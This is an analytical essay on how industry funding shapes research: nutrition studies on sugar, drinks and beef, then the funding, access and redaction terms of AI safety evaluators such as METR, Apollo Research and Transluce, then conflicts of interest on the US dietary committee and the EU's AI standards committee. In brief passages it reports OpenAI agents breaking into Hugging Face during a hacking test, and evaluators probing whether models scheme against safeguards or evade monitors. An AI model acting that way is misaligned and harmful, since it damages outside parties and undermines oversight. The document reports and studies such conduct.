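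The average is low partly because, on some of the pooled topics, most studies reached favourable conclusions even without industry ties. On genetically modified foods, 39 of 51 studies by authors without conflicts were favourable, as were all 41 by authors with conflicts. The resulting ratio, 1.31, is the highest possible with that baseline. Almost every trial of calcium supplements in children found a benefit, whoever funded it. Averaging topics like these with sugary drinks gives a number that describes neither very well.

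The low figure may also be good reason to doubt that the result Lesser's team found for drinks holds for less contested foods. The team chose drinks partly because the subject was controversial and the industry rich, conditions in which they expected bias.

Chartres and colleagues found little evidence on whether industry funding changes a study's results, as opposed to its conclusions. Two of the reports they reviewed checked whether industry-funded studies were more likely to get statistically significant results, and neither found a difference. A third compared effect sizes in studies of soft drinks. The standardised effect on body weight was 0.02 in industry-funded studies and 0.10 in the others, but the difference was not significant among the randomised trials.

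### A beef-funded analysis of beef trials

Sanders, Palacios and colleagues (2024), in *Beef Consumption and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors*, give the best case in defence of industry-funded research. They pooled 20 randomised trials that compared diets containing fresh beef with diets containing less or none. Beef raised LDL cholesterol, which doctors try to lower, by about 2.7 milligrams per decilitre, but had no significant effect on other blood fats or on blood pressure.

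On a standardised scale, beef raised LDL by 0.11 in trials that the beef industry paid for (0.00 to 0.22) and by 0.09 in the others (−0.12 to 0.31). Of the beef-funded trials, 71 per cent were rated at low risk of bias, against 40 per cent of the rest.

The Beef Checkoff, an industry-financed American programme, paid for this analysis. It commented on the early design and saw a report before the authors submitted the paper, though they say they made all the final decisions. One of the four authors had received grants from the programme. This involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and other researchers can check them against the published trials. The weak point is that the comparison is small, and the interval for trials without beef money is so wide that a funding effect as large as the whole effect of beef could go undetected.

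Even if Sanders and colleagues are right that the beef industry funds careful trials that get the same measurements as other trials, the counts of conclusions favorable to the industry could also be right.

### How a sound trial can serve its sponsor

One way funding can change findings is through the choice of comparison food. In the trials that López-Moreno and colleagues collected, red meat usually did no worse than other animal protein, with 16 of 23 comparisons neutral, but seven of the ten comparisons with plant protein were unfavourable to red meat. *Effect of red meat consumption on cardiovascular risk factors* (López-Moreno, López-Gil and colleagues, 2025) combined 36 trials and found that LDL fell by 0.19 mmol/L more (0.03 to 0.36), or about 7 mg/dL, on plant protein than on red meat. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Sanders and colleagues cite an earlier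 estimate of 7.7 mg/dL for replacing red meat with good plant protein, nearly three times their own average for beef.

Industry-funded trials mostly skipped that swap. They compared red meat with chicken, fish or carbohydrates such as pasta and rice, while independent trials covered the full range, according to the Harvard researcher Deirdre Tobias in Oman Observer's *Is red meat bad for your heart?* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. A trial can correctly find that beef and chicken have similar effects on cholesterol, but shortening this to "beef does not affect cholesterol" is misleading. Walter Willett, also at Harvard, said in the same article that nobody can prove the designers left out comparisons on purpose, but he found the trend damning. A spokesperson for the National Cattlemen's Beef Association replied that its members support "gold standard" research and that a healthy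 diet has room for both kinds of protein.

More than half of the trials in the beef-funded analysis also tried to match the saturated fat in the two diets. That is a reasonable way to learn whether beef has effects apart from its fat. But someone who swaps steak for beans also changes how much saturated fat they eat, so a matched trial is little help in predicting how the swap would affect them.

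*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview, which found that most industry-funded drug trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same one. The article also reports that 40 per cent of research projects sponsored by food companies dealt with lack of exercise, while 10 per cent dealt with highly processed food. Such choices of topic can leave highly processed food less studied even if every exercise study is excellent.

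The choice of outcome also matters. Sanders and colleagues pooled only results for blood fats and blood pressure, and they state that red meat might harm the heart in ways these measures miss. A trial that lasts a few weeks or months can measure cholesterol, but very few participants will have heart attacks in that time.

Finally, funding could influence how a review words its conclusions, and two of the reviews that Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues graded show how much room there is for this. A 2008 review funded by the American Beverage Association estimated that each extra serving of sugary drink raised children's body mass index by 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07), and described the association as "near zero". A 2013 review without industry ties estimated an increase of 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) for children and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. The later review included more studies, as well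 as trials in adults. Even so, the ranges of the two estimates for children overlap by more than half, while the conclusions are opposite.

Checks of trial quality aren't designed to catch these problems. Reviewers using the standard Cochrane tool look at how researchers assigned people to groups, whether participants stuck to the plan, how much data went missing, how the team measured the outcome, and whether it reported results selectively. The tool doesn't cover whether the comparison was useful or whether the summary matches the numbers. Reviewers also apply it to one trial at a time, so it can't show that a comparison is missing from the whole set of trials.

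A well-funded trial may score better than others on such checks. In one report in the pooled analysis, industry-funded trials of infant formula had less missing data than other trials. Teimouri's team, however, found lower quality scores among industry-linked meat studies, mostly because more of them were experiments, which generally scored badly. The odds ratio of 16 remained after adjustment for quality score and study design.

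Researchers without a sponsor can also choose comparisons that favour what they already believe. In *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (2025), Nestle answers critics who say that a preference for plant-based diets skews independent work. She agrees that beliefs matter but argues that they bias research in all directions and that researchers with other beliefs can correct them, while funding always biases it towards the sponsor. That correction requires researchers' beliefs to vary. In the 1960s, much of the field already blamed fat for heart disease, which is why the sugar industry could find willing authors for Project 226.

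### Studies that do not say who paid

All these estimates depend on authors declaring their funding. In the drinks study, 95 of 206 articles did not declare any funding, and only 19 per cent of the review articles named a funder. After the team also excluded articles with mixed funding, 76 were left for the main comparison.

Among the 99 meat studies with unclear industry ties, 23 per cent favoured meat, compared with 9 per cent of independent studies and 69 per cent of industry-linked ones. If the unclear group is a mixture of the other two, about a quarter of it had industry ties. That is a guess, since authors who don't report their funding may differ in other ways.

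Undeclared industry funding usually makes sponsorship bias look smaller than it is, because some industry-funded studies are counted as independent, which brings the two groups' average results closer together. It could also make the bias look larger if authors with results unfavorable to their sponsor are less likely to declare the funding, because the declared studies would then be more favorable to industry than industry-funded studies as a whole.

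Authors who name an industry funder often disclose little else. Of the 63 meat studies with declared industry funding, 30 declared no conflict of interest. Only three reported that the sponsor took an active part in the design or analysis, so for most of the others a reader cannot tell how much influence the sponsor had.

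## Who pays for AI safety research and evaluation

Readers of a nutrition paper often cannot tell who paid for it. The funders of AI safety research are usually easier to identify, because most of the money comes from a few developers, large donors and governments. The amounts are harder to determine, and evaluators need more than money from developers.

### The money

Developers' spending on their own safety teams is probably the largest share of the funding, and outsiders have no good way to check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never come close to getting it. In 2026, while staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were working inside Anthropic, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power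 between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report.

Money for outside work is easier to trace. The largest commitment came in September 2026, when Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The other sums below are much smaller, and they do not add up to a meaningful total because some are grants and others are promises.

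| Payer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | At least $1 billion each over five years | September 2026 |
| UK government | £100 million to start what is now the AI Security Institute | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a charitable funder | About $40 million for technical safety research | Early 2025 |
| The Alignment Project, a UK-led fund with government, charity and company money | £27 million, up from £15 million at its launch | February 2026 |
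| The Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative | $17 million for METR | 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | More than $10 million from four developers and several donors | October 2023 |
| OpenAI, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | $10 million in grants to outside researchers | December 2023 |
| US government | Up to $10 million for its AI Safety Institute | 2024 |

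Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan is $200 million a year. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. One year of Anthropic's share would fund forty lines of work at that level. The companies may not spend all they have pledged, and "capacity" could include a good deal besides tests of Anthropic's own models. But even if only half the money arrives, the two companies will spend more in a year than the total offered in any other row of the table.

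Who controls a fund also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, runs the AI Safety Fund, so the developers pay for the research and their own association oversees the grants. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, but the UK's AI Security Institute leads it. A developer that pays researchers directly keeps the most control. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that when Anthropic invited outsiders in 2024 to build new tests of AI models, it offered successful applicants either more funding or a letter of intent to buy the finished product. The site could not establish whether Anthropic planned to take over the successful tests and offer them to its customers, or to encourage a wider range of companies and open projects.

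### Why access matters more than money

AI researchers can study released models much as nutritionists can study any food, and plenty of good safety research needs nothing more. But a developer may use a model internally for months before release, and some of the most worrying questions are about how training shaped it. Answering them requires checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training records and the model's unedited reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers. Only the developer can provide these. OpenAI has let some outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4, but it chooses the groups.

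An evaluator can therefore refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it turns away donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from those companies (tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers measure and charge for model use). The tokens are a subsidy, though probably a minor one compared with the inside access the companies grant.

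That permission gives developers six levers over an evaluation. Most of them have a counterpart in the sugar industry's files.

| Lever | What an AI developer can do | Closest match in the sugar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Pick the evaluator and approve its staff | The Sugar Research Foundation picked Harvard authors likely to reach the conclusion it wanted |
| Scope | Decide which models, records and questions are open | It set the objective of the 1967 review |
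| Advance review | Read the report before the public does | It received drafts of the review |
| Redaction | Take evidence out of the published report | None |
| Delay | Ask the evaluator to wait before publishing | None |
| Renewal | Decline to extend the access | It let the money for Project 259 run out before the rat experiment was finished |

There is probably a reason for the blanks. A study of rats eating sugar contains no trade secrets, so the foundation had little excuse to black out a page, but a report on an unreleased model may contain secrets that would help criminals or rival companies. An evaluator can hardly object to every redaction, which makes redaction the hardest of the six levers for outsiders to judge.

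### FrontierMath

Even an evaluation that needs no special access can give its sponsor an advantage. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Around the same time Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the work.

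Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the change and said many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was holding back as a check. Epoch's contract had stopped it from naming the sponsor until about the o3 launch. Epoch admitted that this was a mistake and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

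Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine, though Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This lower score is not directly comparable with the original, because the released model was a different version running with less computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

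The secrecy resembles that of the 1967 Harvard review, whose readers did not learn about the sugar industry's funding until 49 years later. FrontierMath's funding became known after about ten weeks, which is a real improvement. But FrontierMath was worse in another respect, because its sponsor owned the answers to a test that the sponsor's own models would take, a conflict that funding a literature review does not normally create.

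### Anthropic's terms for METR

Developers have since begun to let some evaluators work inside their offices and systems, which they call embedded evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". On 15 October the company set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator needs expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it.

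Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the access its own risk assessors have. It encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories it defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, but it may not reveal what Anthropic removed. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language report (2026) describes these terms. Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

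Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is too generous because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data and interviews with around fifteen Anthropic employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the report.

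Anthropic could redact any non-public information here, a broader right than the October terms describe. Its stated reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. This may well be a sound safety argument, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers have no way to tell which motive applied.

METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Redactions are not always this serious. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed what OpenAI had taken out, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected METR's conclusions. Readers need this kind of note to know whether an omission matters, and nobody wrote one for the 1967 review.

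### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have very different jobs:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They are to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the safeguards on them, and whether anyone would notice.
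- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A second study would test the systems that monitor its models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests pick up problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

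The fullest published terms for such an arrangement are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before release and may request redactions, but Transluce has editorial control. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

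The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing any results about OpenAI's internal-only models, though its staff will study at least one. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will read them. The public will learn only about released models, although the unreleased ones are the main reason for placing evaluators inside the company.

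To offset these limits, Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar rights, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can use what OpenAI employees tell them in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms at length and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

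In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

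By 4 December the dispute had moved from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite answer. An inconclusive report would do little to embarrass OpenAI, so control over scope can work as well as a veto and is much harder to object to. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for the limit, such as security or staff time.

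Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may still be useful for safety, but it is a stretch to call it outside scrutiny.

### Whether admitted evaluators publish bad news

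METR's record is the best evidence so far on whether an evaluator that depends on developers for access will criticise them. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published a short report in August.

OpenAI presumably did not want more publicity for the attack, but it still named METR as an assessor three months after the report. This was a fairly easy test of whether a developer will keep working with an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings. The agents had attacked another company, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet, and an independent account may have helped restore some trust. A harder test would be a serious problem that only the developer and its evaluator knew about.

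Some of METR's other work comes closer to that. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, so Anthropic faced criticism of its reasoning but not of its conclusion.

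METR also compared the public and private versions of a later Anthropic report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No outsider could have made that point without access to the private report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also reported weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

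So METR does publish bad news. But it is only one organisation, and an unusual one, because it refuses developers' money and has enough donors to do without it. METR also noted in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Nobody knows how often this kind of worry leads evaluators to tone down their reports, and there is no record of reports from evaluators whom developers never gave access.

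### How much bias there is

No study appears to have measured sponsorship bias in AI safety research, as studies have for soft drinks and beef. The closest work, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), found that more than half of the tenure-track computer scientists with known funding at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows many conflicts of interest, but the study did not test whether the money changed anyone's results.

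Such a count would be hard to make for some of the most important questions. There are almost no independent studies of unreleased models to compare with, because every study needs the developer's cooperation. The comparison is possible for released models, and somebody should do it.

For now, there are only individual cases in which a developer's figure differs from an outside one, such as the o3 scores and the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In both, the developer's public figure was more flattering or reassuring. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and people remember gaps like these better than they remember matching results.

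### For and against developer funding

Developers have a good argument that they must pay for much of this work. Their staff know their systems best and can act on a finding the same day. An outside group that applies for a grant may wait months, by which time the model may be obsolete. There are also few other funders. Anthropic pointed out in September that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". The sums from charities and governments in the table above would not cover the work that developers now say they want, let alone the computing power it needs. A company that discovers a flaw in its own model also has a reason to fix it, whereas the sugar industry could do little to make sugar less harmful.

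The argument against developer funding is that a paying developer can influence the result without asking anyone to change the wording. It can favour evaluators who are pleasant to deal with and questions it expects to answer well, and it can let difficult projects lapse. METR has conceded that it relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims in a 2025 review, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff may also matter. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR mentioned in its November report that Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

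Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest. It earns its money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it too could lose work if a finding frightened its customers. Anthropic presents that experience as an advantage, and it may be one as well.

Most of the case against developer funding concerns the developer's control over the money. Funding does less harm if the company has no say in who receives it, what they study or whether it is renewed.

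### Separating the payer from the chooser

Under the latest commitment, AI companies will be clients of the firms that audit them. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The agreement sets dates for voluntary pledges that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

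Funding designs from other fields, such as a pooled levy, show how to avoid that. Under a pooled levy, every company in an industry pays into a common fund and an independent body spends it. American listed companies pay a compulsory fee that finances the board overseeing their auditors, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes the board's work. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has since 1980 taken roughly half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that upheld two studies, fiercely disputed by industry groups, that linked fine particles to early death. The Alignment Project is somewhat like this, except that its contributions are voluntary, so a developer could leave.

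Another design lets a third party assign the assessors. The best evidence for it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required industrial plants to hire private firms to audit their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the normal system, auditors repeatedly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

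The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. It also relied on a measurement that a second team could repeat. A second team can repeat a test on an AI model if the developer keeps the checkpoint and gives the team access, but a judgment about whether a safety argument holds up is harder to check. Perhaps only a handful of groups can do the most demanding work, so random assignment would also make little difference at first, and a neutral body might do better to pick the group that suits the job.

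A contractual right to publish would cost less than either and could start at once. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports provides most of what such a right would, and Apollo's right to explain what it could not see provides some of the rest. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard for such arrangements from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare developers' terms.

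Each design addresses some of the ways a developer can influence its evaluators. A levy would remove the developer's power to threaten their funding, assignment would remove its choice of evaluator, and a right to publish limits its power to review, redact or delay findings. None of them requires a developer to give evaluators access to its systems, which would probably take a law. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

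## Who sits on the committees

The members of an advisory or standards committee decide what a whole field's evidence means for everyone who will follow the text, a wider job than that of an outside evaluator, who reports on one developer's models. A company with a sympathetic member on the committee can influence that decision without paying for any studies. Researchers and campaigners have therefore tried to count the members with industry ties on the dietary advisory committee and on JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards. Their totals vary widely, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a tie.

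### The 2020 dietary committee

The US government appointed 20 experts to the committee for the 2020 Dietary Guidelines. In *Conflicts of interest* (2024, first published online in 2022), Mialon, Serodio and colleagues looked for the members' links to food and drug companies. They searched a large database of academic papers and recorded each member's affiliations, acknowledged funders and declared interests. They defined a conflict of interest as a relationship between a member and an industry body in a given year.

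By that definition, 19 of the 20 members had at least one conflict, and together they had 714. Research funding accounted for 289 of them, board membership for 155 and consulting for 105. Kellogg, Kraft, General Mills and Abbott each had ties to several members, as did the International Life Sciences Institute, which food companies fund.

The total of 714 conflicts sounds worse than it is because the team counted by year, so a member who sat on one company's board for ten years could add ten. One member had 152, more than a fifth of the total, so the average of about 36 per member is not typical. The finding that 19 of the 20 members had conflicts is easier to interpret, but it groups someone with one old research grant with the member who had 152 conflicts.

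Kraak, a nutrition researcher at Virginia Tech, criticized the study on these grounds and others in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service* (2023). Kraak objected that readers could not tell how much a company had paid a consultant, or whether a board seat was still active or paid. Mialon's team set no minimum sum for counting a tie and published no tables that would let others check the count. The team also counted ties going back 20 years, although the government asks members only about the 12 months before they join. Members report those ties on a confidential form, which an ethics officer reviews. The Department of Agriculture's ethics office found nothing on the 20 forms that would prevent any appointment, and concluded that all the members were in "full compliance with the federal ethics rules".

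Kraak's criticisms of the method are mostly fair. The ethics finding is a weaker reply, because Mialon and colleagues mainly objected that the public could not see the members' ties, and members can comply with a confidential procedure without making those ties public. The two departments had considered publishing information about proposed members but told Congress in 2018 that they would not, for privacy reasons. The 12-month period is also short for a scientific career. A grant that ended 13 months before the appointment would not have to appear on the form.

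The Nutrition Coalition, an advocacy group that disputes the official advice to limit saturated fat, paid for the study. The group's executive director, Nina Teicholz, was one of the six authors, yet the paper declared that the sponsor had no input. Kraak called this a direct failure of scientific integrity, and it is hard to see how the declaration could be accurate. The group benefits if readers distrust the committee, so the study's count deserves the same caution as a beef trial funded by the beef industry. The count is easier to check than most sponsored research, though, because the evidence came from the committee members' own publications.

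Kraak also accused the team of defaming 20 unpaid volunteers and called for a public letter of apology. That seems excessive for a paper that largely collected the volunteers' own disclosures.

### How the definition changes the count

The departments first published some information about members' conflicts of interest in 2023, when they appointed the next committee. The four-page document covered one year and pooled the members' answers, so a reader could learn that someone on the committee had a link to the National Cattlemen's Beef Association but not who.

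In *Full Disclosure*, Mensendiek, Morrison and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which members had which ties. They work for U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit that investigates food companies and other businesses. For each of the 20 members, they searched web pages, academic papers and a federal database of drug company payments for ties from roughly the previous five years. Three of the researchers then separately rated the risk of each tie. For example, they classed a direct financial tie to a large food company as high-risk and a tie to a partnership between government and industry as medium-risk.

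Eight members had high-risk ties and one more had a medium-risk tie. Four others had only a "possible" conflict, and seven had none. Abbott had links to four members, and the National Dairy Council and the drug company Novo Nordisk had links to three each. The "possible" category ranged from a large multiyear grant from a food company to a single talk at an industry-funded conference.

| Who counted | Committee | Period covered | What counted | Members |
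|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA ethics office | 2020 | 12 months | Anything that would prevent appointment | 0 of 20 |
| Mialon and colleagues | 2020 | About 20 years | Any tie to a food or drug company | 19 of 20 |
| Mensendiek and colleagues | 2025 | About 5 years | High-risk ties | 8 of 20 |
| Mensendiek and colleagues | 2025 | About 5 years | High- or medium-risk ties | 9 of 20 |
| Mensendiek and colleagues | 2025 | About 5 years | High-risk, medium-risk or possible ties | 13 of 20 |

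Mensendiek and colleagues saw signs of progress, but the drop from 19 to 9 does not prove that the committee became much less conflicted between 2020 and 2025, because the second team searched a period a quarter as long and graded what it found. To measure the change, somebody would have to apply one definition to both committees.

The American Society for Nutrition and the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, both professional societies, accept corporate sponsorship. Mensendiek and colleagues counted leadership posts in such societies but not ordinary membership. Counting membership too would probably have brought the total close to 20.

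A more useful count would match each tie to a decision. A member with a grant from the American Egg Board has a conflict when the committee discusses eggs and probably not when it discusses alcohol. Neither team reported conflicts by topic or tested whether members with ties reached different conclusions from members without them, so their figures are evidence of conflicts of interest but not of capture.

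Companies can also try to influence a committee without having a member on it. Nearly 70 per cent of the comments that organisations sent to the 2020 committee came from the food and drink industry, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Accountability. The January 2026 edition of the guidelines also drew on a panel of experts separate from the official committee.

### How to get a seat on JTC 21

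Two cabinet secretaries choose the dietary committee and publish the members' names, but nobody selects the full membership of JTC 21. JTC 21's main task is to write harmonised standards for the AI systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those used in schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure. A separate code of practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

A person who wants a seat starts with a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in the United Kingdom, which still takes part despite Brexit. The person's employer usually pays a membership fee. Each national body has a mirror committee on AI that follows JTC 21's work and agrees a national position. The national body also appoints experts to JTC 21's working groups, which write the drafts. In those groups, the experts speak for themselves and their employers. National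 delegations vote on the finished drafts.

A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. *Bias baked in*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards. One described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions, who turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European Consumer Organisation, had seen an expert defend a comment by someone from the same company in another country's delegation. The working groups decide by consensus, so it matters that one company's view can look like broad support from seven countries.

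Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and in February 2024 the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in its Dublin office. Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, which limits their formal power, but interviewees thought they had a subtler influence. One said that a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

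It is harder to tell whom consultants represent. People at a JTC 21 meeting hear a consultant's name and country, and no rule requires the consultant to say publicly who is paying. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office, but the organisation did not name a case. Consultants have reasons not to name their clients, since clients often expect confidentiality and a comment probably carries more weight if it seems to come from an independent specialist.

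EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no votes. The EU gives them a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. A non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

These groups do hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules). The consumer body has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness.

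### Two counts that disagree

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who appeared to work on JTC 21, mainly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

The European Commission at first agreed with the general picture. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It said that more than 200 experts were registered but that there were no official figures on who employed them.

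Thirteen months later the European Commission gave a different answer to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into the standards. The Commission said a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's inclusiveness task group showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

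The two counts may not contradict each other, because a lot depends on where the consultants go. Only 54 of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list worked directly for companies:

- With the consultants on the industry side, industry has 78 of 143 people, or 55 per cent.
- With the consultants on the other side, industry has 54 of 143, or 38 per cent.

The same committee could produce both results if many consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire. This is a guess, because the Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified consultants. It also did not say how many people answered, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply.

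Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list, which relied on LinkedIn, was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, but it saw no reason to expect a bias. However, consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they may be more likely than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee, which could lead the list to overstate their share.

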